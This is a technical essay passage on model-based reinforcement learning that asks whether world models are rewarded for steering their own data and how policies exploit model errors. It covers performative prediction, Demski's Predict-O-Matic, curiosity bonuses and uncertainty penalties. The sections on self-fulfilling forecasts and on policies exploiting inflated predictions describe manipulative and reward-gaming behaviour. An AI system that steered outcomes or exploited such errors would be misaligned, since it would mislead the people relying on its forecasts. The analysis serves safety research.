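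Including this term would take a developer extra work. Izzo and colleagues include it with an algorithm that estimates how the data respond to a model's parameters by comparing the data from successive versions of the model. To avoid fitting noise, they require at least as many past versions as the model has parameters. Even Ha and Schmidhuber's small world model had about 4.8 million parameters.

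They developed the algorithm because stable models can be far from optimal, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) also stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. That gap is a defect for a bank that wants the lowest possible loss, but it is desirable for an agent that is supposed to maximise reward, because closing it in the two rooms would require a false forecast and reduce reward.

### When the loop settles and when it cycles

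Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere) and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In the coin example, retraining from $a=0$ gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and approaches 0.25.

An agent can easily violate the last condition, because a tiny change in a forecast can switch the policy from one action to another. Suppose a robot has to push a block to a target 2 metres away. A soft push, with force 1, moves the block 1 metre, and a hard push, with force 2, moves it 4 metres. The model has a single parameter $k$ and predicts a distance of $k$ times the force.

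After a soft push, training sets $k=1$. The model then predicts that a hard push will land the block on the target, so the robot pushes hard and the block slides 4 metres. Training on that push sets $k=2$. The model now predicts that a soft push will land the block on the target, so the robot goes back to pushing softly. The cycle never ends, and the block misses the target by 1.5 metres on average.

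A replay buffer reduces the swings. If training fits $k$ to all past pushes by least squares, the robot ends up making about eight soft pushes for every hard one and misses by 1.1 metres on average. A model with a separate parameter for each push would learn both distances, and the robot would then always push softly. So the cycling happens because the model is too simple for its task and the data depend on the policy, and nothing in this process favours predictable pushes.

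### Letting the model or the policy lead

The game between a model player and a policy player in the first section had each player improve its own score while treating the other as fixed. Rajeswaran and colleagues also analyse a version called a Stackelberg game, in which one player leads and the other follows. The follower responds as well as it can to the leader's parameters, and the leader optimises its own score with that response taken into account. If the model leads, the problem is

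$$\min_\phi\ L(\phi,\theta^*(\phi)),\qquad \theta^*(\phi)=\arg\max_\theta J(\theta;\phi).$$

Solving this game exactly, with the world model as leader and the policy as follower, would give a performatively optimal world model. Perdomo and colleagues point out the same equivalence for a bank that sets its lending rule first and applicants who then adapt to it. The leader's full gradient includes the derivative of the follower's response, so the world model's gradient would include the data-shift term.

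With the Kullback-Leibler loss that Rajeswaran and colleagues use, the term would be zero for a perfect model, whose loss is zero in both rooms. But an algorithm that estimated the term from experience would need a score for each recorded outcome, and the obvious one is the log-loss, which includes the randomness of the coin. Training on that estimate could then change the model in a way that keeps the agent out of the noisy room, even though training on the Kullback-Leibler loss would not.

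If the policy leads instead, the problem is

$$\max_\theta\ J(\theta;\phi^*(\theta)),\qquad \phi^*(\theta)=\arg\min_\phi L(\phi,\theta).$$

The full gradient includes the effect of the policy's data on the model's forecasts. This gives the policy no incentive to collect misleading data if the model always fits well enough to predict the policy's real return, because $J(\theta;\phi^*(\theta))$ is then the real return and the full gradient is the one the policy should follow. If the model is too small to fit everything, the policy could raise its score by seeking out data that inflate the forecasts.

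The practical algorithms keep neither extra term, because Rajeswaran and colleagues drop the derivative of the follower's response and leave the full gradient to future work. The leader then differs from the follower only in being updated more slowly. When the policy leads, the algorithm fits the model closely to the latest data and then changes the policy a little. When the model leads, the algorithm optimises the policy fully against the current model, collects new data, and updates the model slowly, in practice by training it briefly on all the data so far.

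On four simulated robot tasks, both versions learned steadily and much faster than with the simultaneous small updates described in the first section. An algorithm that fully re-optimised both players in every round made no consistent progress. The researchers attributed this to abrupt changes in the model and the policy, as in the block example.

The choice of leader also mattered when conditions changed midway through training. When the researchers altered the length of a robot's forearm, the version with a leading policy recovered faster because it relied on recent data. When they moved the robot's goals, the version with a leading model adapted faster because its model was accurate over a wider area. Both advantages come from how each version uses old data, and neither requires the model to steer the policy.

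### Prediction and postdiction

The order of events is another reason ordinary training doesn't reward a model for influencing its data. Steven Byrnes points out in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021) that most of what people call predictive learning is *postdictive*, meaning that the model guesses something that has already happened but that it hasn't yet seen. A language model in training, for example, guesses the next word of a text that somebody may have written years earlier.

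Byrnes illustrates a truly predictive update with a passenger who boards a train at 8:00 and expects to arrive before the scheduled time of 9:00. The train arrives at 9:15, and the passenger works out what they should have thought at 8:00. The forecast came before the outcome and could have affected it. A system that learned this way might learn to make forecasts that make themselves come true.

World models learn by predicting outcomes that have already been recorded. If a robot opened the garage door on Tuesday and training draws that step from the buffer on Wednesday, the model's prediction can't change what was behind the door. Training on that step therefore can't reward the model for influencing the outcome.

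Critics can be different. Byrnes notes that temporal-difference learning, a standard way to train them, is generally predictive, because the agent acts on a value estimate before it sees the rewards that will correct it. The gradient still offers separate protection against training the critic to influence the return, because it moves the estimate towards the observed return and treats that return as a fixed number, as with MuZero's value loss.

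Treutlein and Hudson show in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that this protection can work even when forecasts affect outcomes. They consider a system that issues a probability, observes the outcome, and differentiates its score with the outcome held fixed. Under suitable conditions, the system converges to an honest forecast, one that is correct given its own influence. Training the same system by trial and error, for example with a policy gradient on its forecasts, would bring back the missing term. A search that keeps the training settings with the lowest accumulated loss, as in population-based training, could also bring it back.

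### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) presents the opposite worry. A company builds a machine to answer questions about the future as accurately as possible, and people act on its answers. If it predicts that shares will rise, people buy them and the price goes up. Several different answers might come true if the machine gave them, and a machine optimised for accuracy might select those that make the world more predictable, whether or not people would want that world.

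In a more technical post, *Partial Agency*, Demski explains why supervised learning, which is how world models are trained, tends not to work this way. Suppose a network could make a later question much easier by giving a slightly worse answer to an earlier one. The loss on the earlier question penalises the weights that produced the worse answer. The small loss on the later question rewards only the weights that produced the answer to it, with no particular credit to those that made the question easier.

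Similarly, a falsely low forecast of the reward in the garage may keep the robot in the living room, where the prediction loss is small. When training samples a living-room step, the gradient improves predictions about the living room but doesn't reinforce the false forecast for keeping the loss low. If training samples an old garage step, the gradient corrects the forecast. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, does adjust earlier behaviour based on its effect on later scores, so it would matter if prediction loss entered the reward.

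Demski's argument is informal, and he asks whether anyone can formalise it. He accepts that the same weights might happen to produce both the worse answer and the easy one, but expects this to be fragile. The argument also covers only what training rewards, and Treutlein and Hudson caution that a network trained with the right incentives could still pursue a different objective in new situations.

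### How forecasts drift without any incentive

Postdiction does not prevent feedback from distorting a model. Byrnes imagines people secretly watching a model's guesses about share prices. When the model keeps predicting a rise, they conclude that the share is undervalued and buy it, which pushes the price up. When it predicts a fall, they do nothing, because they don't like betting against shares. Predicted rises therefore come true more often than predicted falls, and after many rounds the model stops predicting falls.

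Every update in this example is postdictive, and each one correctly moves the forecast towards what happened. The distortion arises because the model can't see the purchases. Byrnes suggests three remedies:

- Consult the model only after its training has ended.
- Consult it during training, but keep the resulting decisions from affecting its data.
- Give the model the information that people acted on its guesses.

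An agent's planner normally falls under the third remedy, because the world model receives the agent's actions as input. Suppose a share has a 50% chance of rising if a trading agent leaves it alone and a 90% chance if the agent buys. A model that receives the action as input can learn both probabilities, however often the agent buys. Without that input, the model learns an average that depends on the policy, such as 70% if the agent buys half the time. If a higher forecast makes the agent buy more, the forecast can climb to 90%, and the share will look like a bargain because of the agent's own buying.

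So the loop mostly affects which situations and actions the model learns about, and has less effect on what it learns about each. The exception is when the environment reacts to the agent's habits. If a family starts locking the kitchen because the robot always arrives at noon, the same action in the same room has a different result. The model can learn this only if its latent state includes some trace of the habit or the family's response.

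A replay buffer meets some of the conditions behind these arguments and not others.

| Condition | Relevant to | Does it hold for a replay buffer? |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome exists before the model guesses it | Postdiction | Yes |
| The model sees the actions that follow from its forecasts | Byrnes's third remedy | Yes for the agent's own actions, but not always for other people's |
| The same model always leads to the same data | Performative prediction | No, because the buffer also holds experience from older policies |
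| A small change in the model causes a small change in the data | Convergence to a stable point | Not always, but old data slow the change |
| The loss is strongly convex in the parameters | Convergence to a stable point | Not for neural networks in general |
| Forecasts influence later outcomes | Predict-O-Matic | Yes, through the policy |
| Training rewards forecasts for that influence | Predict-O-Matic | No, if the gradient holds the recorded data fixed |

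Later work relaxes some of the conditions. Izzo and colleagues describe results showing that, under further assumptions, retraining still converges when the data depend on the previous distribution as well as the current model, which is closer to a buffer that fills gradually. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its weights, which suits an agent whose policy responds only to those predictions. These results don't guarantee that retraining will converge for a particular agent, but a failure to converge would not give its model an incentive to steer.

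### Telling drift from steering

*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that brings about its own truth. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, describe predictive systems that steer the world towards some outcomes rather than others. Both descriptions fit the share-price model even though training never rewarded it for moving prices, because they concern only a prediction's effect. Whether the model has an incentive depends on whether that effect helps explain why training produced the prediction.

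The direction in which the loss moves is one clue to whether training takes account of the model's effect on the data. In the trading example, drift makes the world more predictable, and the loss falls from 0.693 nats when the agent never buys to 0.325 when it always does. In the two-room example, ordinary training can raise the loss. Correcting the noisy room's forecast from 0.9 to 1.2, as described in the first section, moves an agent that always picks the room with the higher forecast out of the quiet room, and the model's loss rises from 0 to 0.693. A model trained to minimise its loss, including through its effect on the data, would have kept the forecast below 1.0.

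But drift can also favour predictable places. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, warns that retraining methods may implicitly favour models with less variable data. An agent could show this bias if the noisy room's reward were itself random. A streak of low rewards could push the forecast below 1.0, and the agent would then leave and collect no more data to correct the forecast. This can't happen in the quiet room, so over many training runs more agents would end up there, even if the noisy room's average reward were higher.

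Researchers could separate the two explanations by sending the agent into the noisy room in 5% of episodes, regardless of its policy, and keeping the reward there at exactly 1.2. If drift caused the low forecast, ordinary training on these visits would correct it and the agent would switch rooms. A model that minimised its loss by also accounting for how its forecasts change the data would raise the forecast only to just under 1.0, so the agent would still prefer the quiet room. The remaining forecast error would add only about $0.05\times0.2^2=0.002$ to the model's average loss, while a correct forecast would send the agent into the noisy room every time, where the model's loss would be 0.693 nats per episode.

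## How the errors that training leaves behind steer the policy

A forecast that is too low can keep an agent out of a room, as in the previous section. A forecast that is too high has the opposite effect, because a policy trained to maximise predicted return favours actions whose return the model overestimates. The model may predict a reward that never comes, or get the dynamics wrong in the policy's favour, for example by predicting that a gripper will hold a cup that would really slip. This is called model exploitation, and it can happen even if no gradient from the prediction loss reaches the policy.

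### Why the best-looking plan tends to be overrated

Suppose ten actions are each worth exactly 1.0, and the model's forecast for each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. No single forecast is biased, but the highest of the ten averages 1.31. An agent that picks the highest forecast gets 1.0. In general,

$$\mathbb E\big[\max_a \hat J(a)\big]\ \ge\ \max_a \mathbb E\big[\hat J(a)\big],$$

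where $\hat J(a)$ is the forecast for action $a$. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) uses to explain the same bias in data-driven decisions, known as the optimizer's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) adds that a model can perform well overall and still overestimate a few cases, which are the ones an optimiser will pick.

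If we add an eleventh action worth 1.2, which the agent has tried so often that its forecast is exact, at least one of the other ten forecasts will still exceed 1.2 about 82% of the time. The agent then picks the action with the highest forecast and loses 0.2 of reward. It has chosen a badly predicted action over a perfectly predicted one, so it can't be seeking low prediction loss.

The agent doesn't favor actions with high prediction loss either. If the ten forecasts were all 0.5 lower, their mean squared error would rise from 0.04 to 0.29, but the agent would almost always choose the eleventh action, because the policy responds to the forecasts, not to the loss. Separate training therefore keeps prediction loss from becoming a goal, but the model's mistakes can still do harm because the policy acts on them.

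### Rare errors and objective mismatch

The prediction loss weights an error by how common the situation is in the data, regardless of how much a plan depends on that prediction. Suppose 5 of a delivery robot's 10,000 recorded steps cross a patch of ice. The robot fell every time, but the model predicts a 0.7% chance of falling. The log-loss on each of those steps is about 5 nats, which adds 0.0025 nats to the average. If the ice lies on the shortest route, the planner may send every delivery across it.

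Lambert and colleagues measured how well the likelihood a model assigns to data predicts the reward a planner earns with that model. For each of 1,000 models of the cart-pole task and 2,400 of the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, they compared the planner's average reward over ten trials with the model's likelihood on different datasets. On expert runs, higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward. This trend weakened as the data covered more of the possible situations, and they found no clear relationship on data covering the whole range. This makes sense if accuracy matters mostly along the path the planner takes.

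They then tried giving less weight to training examples far from an expert's path. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good path in advance. Models trained only on points very close to the path did worse, because they were unreliable once the planner strayed from it.

A less accurate model can be better for training a policy. *PWM* (Georgiev, Giridhar et al., 2025) compares two small networks on the task of choosing an angle at which to throw a ball past a wall. The smoother network had the larger error (1.13 against 0.71), but gradient descent through it ended 3.47 from the optimum, compared with 16.05 for the other network. Gradient descent through the exact dynamics ended 16.85 from the optimum, because the ball sticks to the wall, which creates a jump in the score.

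### Which errors new experience corrects

An agent that keeps acting in the real environment corrects overestimates much more readily than underestimates. Suppose a robot has three routes with true values of 1.0, 1.0 and 1.3, the model forecasts 1.4, 1.2 and 0.9, and the robot always takes the route with the highest forecast. It tries the first route and then the second, and training lowers both forecasts to 1.0. Both are still higher than 0.9, so the robot never tries the third route, which is the best. The model's loss on the robot's new experience can be zero while this error persists because, as in the two-room example, the robot never collects the data that would correct it.

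If the robot learns from a fixed dataset or inside a frozen model, as Dreamer 4 does, it also never finds out that the first route is overrated, so it keeps choosing that route for a reward that exists only in the model. A frozen model gets less reliable as the policy changes, because the policy leads the robot away from the situations in the training data.

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a language-model agent on text-based science tasks. The agent's world model predicts the results of several candidate actions, a critic scores the predictions, and the comparisons help train the policy. The paper examined pairs of actions that had led to different real outcomes and that the critic had scored far apart. Late in training, the better action scored higher in 88–93% of these pairs when the world model was continually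 updated, and in 53–64% when it was frozen. The agent with the frozen model ended with about the same success rate as one trained without a world model (38.7% and 39.3%). The method gives little weight to comparisons that real outcomes don't support, which probably kept the frozen model from doing more harm.

*Rollback* (2026) reports a similar gap for a robot policy that plays curling. On 64 real episodes, the frozen model's image error nearly doubled between the first and last quarters of the episode, while the updated model's grew by 38%. The updated model had trained on those episodes, so the comparison is biased in its favour. In one episode, the frozen model moved a stone from the centre of the target to its edge, an error that changes the score the policy learns from.

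### A policy that exploited a simulated game

Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, measured exploitation in a game where two teams of five heroes fight over towers. The policy trained only in imagined games, each 1,400 steps long. After every update, Kieto tested it in real games against a fixed opponent. The policy won only from one side of the map, as did the opponent when it played itself, so the win rates below are for that side.

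In two early runs, the policy repeatedly rose to about 30 wins out of 60 and then fell to between 0 and 8 within four to six updates. Nothing Kieto measured inside the imagined games tracked the collapse, and the correlation between imagined reward and real wins was only 0.23. In the real games, kills and deaths fell along with wins, because the policy was learning to stop fighting. Kieto attributes this to a penalty for dying combined with a model that awarded too many experience points for safe play.

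The world model kept retraining on the policy's latest games throughout, so fresh data alone did not prevent the collapse. The reward may have contributed, since removing the penalty for dying delayed the collapse by about ten updates. Adding a penalty for moving away from an earlier policy prevented it. The agent won 70.2% of 600 real games with both changes and an anchor policy that was replaced only when a new policy did better in real games.

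In a separate experiment, Kieto isolated the world model's effect by freezing two versions of it and training the same starting policy in each. That policy won 53% of its games before this training. The older version of the model predicted the right number of tower falls on its own training data, but far too many on games that the final policy played. The policy trained in the older version ended up slightly worse than it started.

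| Comparison | Frozen or older model | Model updated on the policy's data |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues: success on science tasks | 38.7% | 47.2% |
| *Rollback*: average image error | 19.52 | 12.96 |
| Kieto: predicted tower falls per real one | 1.79 | 1.16 |
| Kieto: real games won after training | 49.0% | 58.2% |

A policy trained in a frozen model doesn't always exploit the model's errors. In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy for 200 steps inside a frozen video model. The policy's success rate in a conventional physics simulator rose from 61.7% to 73.2%, close to the video model's estimate of 71.9%. But they deliberately kept the training short, and a longer run would give the policy more chance to find errors. They also tested a second video model, which underestimated the success rates of the three best of eight policies by 12 to 18 percentage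 points. A developer who used it to choose between policies could easily reject a good one.

### How far ahead to trust the model

One way to limit exploitation is to keep imagined rollouts short. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, derived a bound on how far the real return can fall below the predicted one:

$$J_{\text{model}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\ \le\ \frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big[2\epsilon_\pi+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\epsilon_m+2\epsilon_\pi\big)\Big].$$

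$r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\epsilon_m$ is the model's error on the data it was trained on, and $\epsilon_\pi$ is how far the policy has moved since it collected those data. Both $\epsilon$ terms measure differences in probability and lie between 0 and 1. If the policy hasn't moved, $r_{\max}=1$ and $\epsilon_m=0.01$, the possible shortfall is 1.8 at $\gamma=0.9$, where the highest possible return is 10. At $\gamma=0.99$, the possible shortfall is 198 and the highest possible return is 100, so the bound guarantees nothing.

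Their algorithm, Model-Based Policy Optimization, therefore starts rollouts from real recorded states and runs them for only $k$ steps. The bound on the shortfall then simplifies to

$$\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big[\frac{\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}+k\,\epsilon_{m'}\Big],$$

where $\epsilon_{m'}$ is the model's error in situations that the current policy meets. The first term shrinks as $k$ grows, because more of the evaluation reflects the current policy instead of the old one. The second grows with every step that relies on the model. An extra step is worthwhile as long as $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi>\epsilon_{m'}$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon_\pi=0.1$, the best length is 69 steps if $\epsilon_{m'}=0.05$, 11 steps if it is 0.09, and zero if it is 0.1 or more.

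If $\epsilon_{m'}$ is unknown, the worst-case assumption is $\epsilon_m+2\epsilon_\pi$. Each extra step then adds more error than it can remove, so the best rollout length is zero and the agent shouldn't use the model at all. Janner and colleagues found this too pessimistic. They measured the error on new policies and found that it rose more slowly when the model had trained on more data, which justifies short rollouts.

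*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a related limit. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality, and proves that almost any imperfect model is exploitable when the set of possible policies is large. This is a weaker claim than that training will find such a pair. The paper also asks when both differences in a reversed pair can exceed a tolerance $\varepsilon$. For rewards between 0 and 1, and a model whose probabilities are off by at most $\delta$ in any situation, they can't if

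$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ \le\ \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The left side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the guarantee covers a horizon of 11 steps. DreamerV3's discount of 0.997 gives a horizon of about 333 steps, for which $\delta$ must be below 0.00001. Dreamer's rollouts last only 15 steps, but its critic's estimates extend much further. The limit describes the worst possible model, so the damage in practice may be far smaller.

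Short horizons seem to help. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual returns when swinging up a jointed pendulum, and suggests the reason is that its planner looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained robot policies in a video model that sometimes showed a successful grasp when the real one failed. It started some rollouts close to difficult moments, so that fewer errors could build up first, and updated the model once on data from the improved policy. Average success on simulated tasks rose from 40.5% to 69.5%, compared with 50.9% for an earlier method that did neither. *WoVR* also used a better video model than the earlier method, so the comparison doesn't show how much the shorter rollouts contributed.

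### Losses that weight errors by their effect on value

Another approach is to change which errors the prediction loss penalises most. MuZero's value loss does this in part, by training the model to predict future reward. A more direct version penalises the difference between the average values of the real and predicted next states. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Voelcker, Liao and colleagues, 2022) points out that the critic's estimates are often nonsense in unexplored states, so a model can reduce this loss by predicting an impossible state that happens to have the right value.

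Their alternative keeps the prediction near the observed state $s'$ and weights each error by how strongly it affects the critic's value $V$:

$$\ell=\sum_i\Big(\frac{\partial V}{\partial s'_i}\,(\hat s_i-s'_i)\Big)^2.$$

If the value changes by 5 per metre of a pedestrian's position and by 0.1 per metre of a parked lorry's, a 1-metre error in predicted position adds 25 to the loss for the pedestrian and 0.01 for the lorry.

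Voelcker and colleagues put this loss into Model-Based Policy Optimization and tested it on a simulated one-legged robot. As they made the world model smaller, performance dropped quickly with the likelihood loss but stayed stable with theirs. When they added 15 irrelevant variables to the observations, the likelihood version did no better than random, while their version still moved the robot forward somewhat. With full-sized models and ordinary observations, the two performed about equally on most tasks.

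*Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods* (Abachi, Ghavamzadeh and Farahmand, 2021) instead trains the model to reproduce the policy's gradient, so the loss depends on the current policy as well as the critic. This method also helped most when the model was too small to learn everything.

These losses penalise errors in both directions, so they don't reward the model for optimistic forecasts. They also give the policy no reason to seek predictable situations. But, like Policy-Shaped Prediction, they make the model less neutral, because what it learns depends on what the agent already values. Suppose a car's critic was never trained on a cyclist entering the road, and its value estimates ignore cyclists' positions. An error of 3 metres in a cyclist's predicted position adds nothing to the loss, whereas an ordinary prediction loss would penalise it. If the critic is trained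 only on the resulting rollouts, it may never learn that cyclists matter.

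## Rewards computed from the model's own error or uncertainty

Value-weighted losses change what the model learns, but they leave the policy's reward alone. A designer can also put the model's error into the reward itself:

$$r'_t=r_t\pm\beta\,u_t.$$

Here $r_t$ is the task reward, $u_t$ measures the world model's error, uncertainty or surprise, and $\beta$ is a positive weight. The term is a bonus if the sign is plus and a penalty if it is minus. This is the most direct route from prediction to action. If $u_t$ is the prediction loss, the policy's objective becomes $J\pm\beta L$, so ordinary policy training also follows the derivative of $L$ with respect to $\theta$, which decoupled training ignores.

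In the two-room example from the first section, a penalty makes the agent choose the quiet room once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.29, the 0.2 gap in reward divided by the coin's loss of 0.693. A bonus raises the noisy room's reward to $1.2+0.693\beta$, which strengthens the agent's existing preference for that room. If the rewards were swapped, so that the quiet room gave 1.2 and the noisy one 1.0, a bonus with $\beta$ above about 0.29 would make the agent choose the worse room.

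### Rewarding error

A bonus for prediction error is a form of curiosity, like the term LeCun suggested for his agent's cost. Schmidhuber proposed such bonuses in 1991. They are most useful when the task reward is so rare that an agent acting at random would never find it.

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used the bonus

$$u_t=\tfrac12\lVert\hat e_{t+1}-e_{t+1}\rVert^2,$$

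where $e_{t+1}$ is an encoding of the next image and $\hat e_{t+1}$ is the model's prediction of it. They tested the bonus in a nine-room maze from the video game Doom, where the only reward is for finding a vest. From a start 270 steps away by the best route, an agent without the bonus never learned to find the vest, while one with the bonus learned to find it every time.

Pathak and colleagues also trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with no reward except curiosity. It got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies. They suggest that this is because an agent that dies early sees only the familiar start of the level. So a bonus for prediction error can give an agent a reason to stay alive, even without a reward for surviving.

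The bonus shrinks as the model learns. When the trained agent was moved to the third level, it covered an average distance of 319, but only 97 after further training there on curiosity alone. The agent couldn't get past a difficult point, the part before that point no longer gave it much of a bonus, and its policy gradually got worse.

This kind of bonus depends on what actually happened, so an agent that wants to plan for it has to forecast its own model's error. Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018), in *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, built an agent that does this. Its world model fills in a missing action from the images before and after it. A second network, the loss model, predicts how large the world model's loss will be over the next 40 steps, and the agent chooses actions with probability

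$$\pi(a\mid s_t)\propto\exp\Big(b\sum_{k=1}^{40}\hat\ell_{t+k}(s_t,a)\Big),$$

where $\hat\ell$ is the predicted loss and $b$ sets how strongly the agent favours high values. One part of the agent therefore tries to make the other fail.

Haber and colleagues put the agent in a simulated room with an object it could push from nearby. The agent eventually spent 59% of its time within reach of the object, compared with 0.4% for an agent that acted at random. With two objects in the room, it learned to bring them together and play with both. The world model's training loss rose as the agent moved on to harder interactions, but the model got better. On a fixed set of test interactions, it identified the forces on the object 44.4% of the time, compared with 39.8% for a model that learned from random behaviour. A rising loss can therefore mean that the agent has found harder data.

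### The noisy television

Some prediction errors never shrink with training. Pathak and colleagues repeat Schmidhuber's example of an agent watching a television that shows white noise. The agent can never learn to predict the next frame, so if it is rewarded for prediction error, it could watch forever. Leaves moving in a breeze would have much the same effect.

The noisy room with swapped rewards has this problem. At $\beta=0.5$, the agent gets $1.0+0.35=1.35$ there and 1.2 in the quiet room, so it chooses the noisy room and gives up 0.2 of task reward in every episode. More training doesn't help because it can't reduce the coin's 0.693 nats.

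The difficulty with rewarding prediction error is that the error mixes noise that the model can't learn (aleatoric uncertainty) with ignorance that more data would remove (epistemic uncertainty). For example, a picture behind a closed door might be equally likely to show the sun or the moon. The model's loss on its first look at the picture is 0.693 nats, the same as for a coin toss. On the second look the loss is 0, because the picture doesn't change, but the loss on the next coin toss is still 0.693 nats. Opening the door is therefore useful exploration, unlike watching more coin tosses.

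Pathak and colleagues tried to remove the noise by choosing what to predict. They trained their encoder to infer the agent's action from the images before and after it. This training doesn't push the encoder to keep leaves or static, which don't depend on the action. To test this, they replaced 40% of the agent's view in the maze with white noise. Their agent still found the vest every time, while a version that predicted pixels did much worse. The test shows that noise can drown out the useful part of the bonus, but it couldn't show whether an agent would go and watch noise, because the noise covered the same part of the view wherever the agent went.

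Their encoder also can't exclude noise that the agent causes. If the agent can either toss a coin or leave it alone, a changed face means that the agent tossed it. Training therefore pushes the encoder to record the face, and each toss earns the agent a bonus that never shrinks.

Another option is to reward the policy for the model's learning instead of its error. Schmidhuber suggested this too, but in 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no practical way to measure that learning. Latyshev and Panov list several attempts, including VIME, which rewards observations according to how much they change the model. On the vest task, Pathak and colleagues report an average score of 46% for VIME and 26% for the algorithm it builds on.

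*Reinforcement Learning with World Model* (Liu, Gu and Liu, 2020) keeps the error bonus but reduces its weight $\beta$ to zero during training. In the swapped two rooms, the agent would leave the noisy room once $\beta$ fell below 0.29. This limits how long the noise can distract the agent, but the time already spent in the noisy room is lost.

### Rewarding disagreement

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train several models on the same data and reward the agent for reaching situations where their predictions differ. Plan2Explore, which Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, built on the first Dreamer, applies this to latent states. Five small networks predict the encoding of the next image, and the bonus is the variance of their predictions:

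$$u(s,a)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\mu_k(s,a)-\bar\mu(s,a)\big)^2,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the prediction of network $k$, $\bar\mu$ is their average, and $K=5$.

If heads is 1 and tails is 0, the five networks might start by predicting 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for a coin toss, which gives a bonus of 0.1. With enough tosses they all converge on 0.5 and the bonus falls to zero, even though each prediction still has a squared error of 0.25. Well-trained models agree in both rooms, so a bonus or penalty for disagreement would not change the agent's choice.

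Sekar and colleagues derive the bonus as an approximation to the information that an observation $o'$ would give about the model's unknown parameters $w$:

$$I(o';w\mid s,a)=H(o'\mid s,a)-H(o'\mid w,s,a).$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about the observation, and the second is what would remain if the agent knew the right parameters. The difference is $0.693-0=0.693$ nats for the picture behind the door and $0.693-0.693=0$ for a coin that the agent knows to be fair.

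Another advantage is that the agent can compute the disagreement among its five networks without knowing what actually happened. Plan2Explore can therefore compute it for imagined futures as well as recorded ones, and plan a route to places it has never been. To test how much planning ahead matters, Sekar and colleagues gave another agent the same bonus but let it look only one step beyond its recordings. After a little practice on each of eight tasks, that agent averaged 259 points, while Plan2Explore averaged 644.

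In the main experiment, each agent explored a simulated robot's environment for 3.5 million steps without task reward. Sekar and colleagues then trained a new policy for each task inside the resulting world model.

| What guided exploration | Average score on 20 tasks |
|---|---|
| Disagreement (Plan2Explore) | 564 |
| Prediction error | 489 |
| Random actions | 342 |
| The task reward itself (Dreamer) | 695 |

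These environments contain little randomness, so Plan2Explore's lead over prediction error is weak evidence of how it would handle noisy televisions. Random actions also did better than Plan2Explore on all three tasks that involve spinning or turning an object with a robotic finger.

The bonus in Plan2Explore trains only the exploration policy. The policy that later performs the task is trained to maximise predicted task reward, so the bonus affects the information available to it but not its objective. Latyshev and Panov contrast such exploration policies with the more common practice of adding the bonus to the task reward, which they note biases the original problem.

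Newer agents still use these bonuses. *InDRiVE* (2025) trains a DreamerV3 world model for simulated driving before giving the agent any task, using a bonus based on disagreement among networks that predict the next discrete codes. The robot in *Learning to See through Action* (2026) uses a curiosity signal from its world model to collect images that improve its vision. Collecting good data is the robot's only task, so the bonus doesn't compete with another one.

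### Penalising uncertainty

For an agent that learns from a fixed dataset, uncertainty is a warning of model exploitation, and Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract that uncertainty from the reward. Their argument starts from a measure $u$ that is never smaller than the model's true error. With a large enough weight $\lambda$, the penalised return is then a lower bound on the real one:

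$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{\pi,\,p_\phi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_t-\lambda u_t\big)\Big].$$

A policy that scores well by this measure must do at least as well in the real environment, so it can't benefit from the model's mistakes. However, the guarantee requires a large penalty. If rewards are at most 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the theory sets $\lambda=99$, so an error of 0.01 in the model's probabilities reduces the reward by 0.99.

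In theory, this penalty doesn't discourage noise, because an exact $u$ would be zero in both rooms for a perfect model. But the agent can't measure its model's true error. In practice, Yu and colleagues train several models, each of which predicts an average outcome and a spread around it, and use the largest spread:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\max_i\lVert\Sigma_i(s,a)\rVert_F.$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, and the term after $\lambda$ is the largest standard deviation that any of the models predicts. For a fair coin, this standard deviation is 0.5, however well the models have learned. The penalty lowers the noisy room's reward to $1.2-0.5\lambda$, so the agent chooses the quiet room once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.4. MOPO's practical penalty therefore gives the policy a preference for predictable outcomes.

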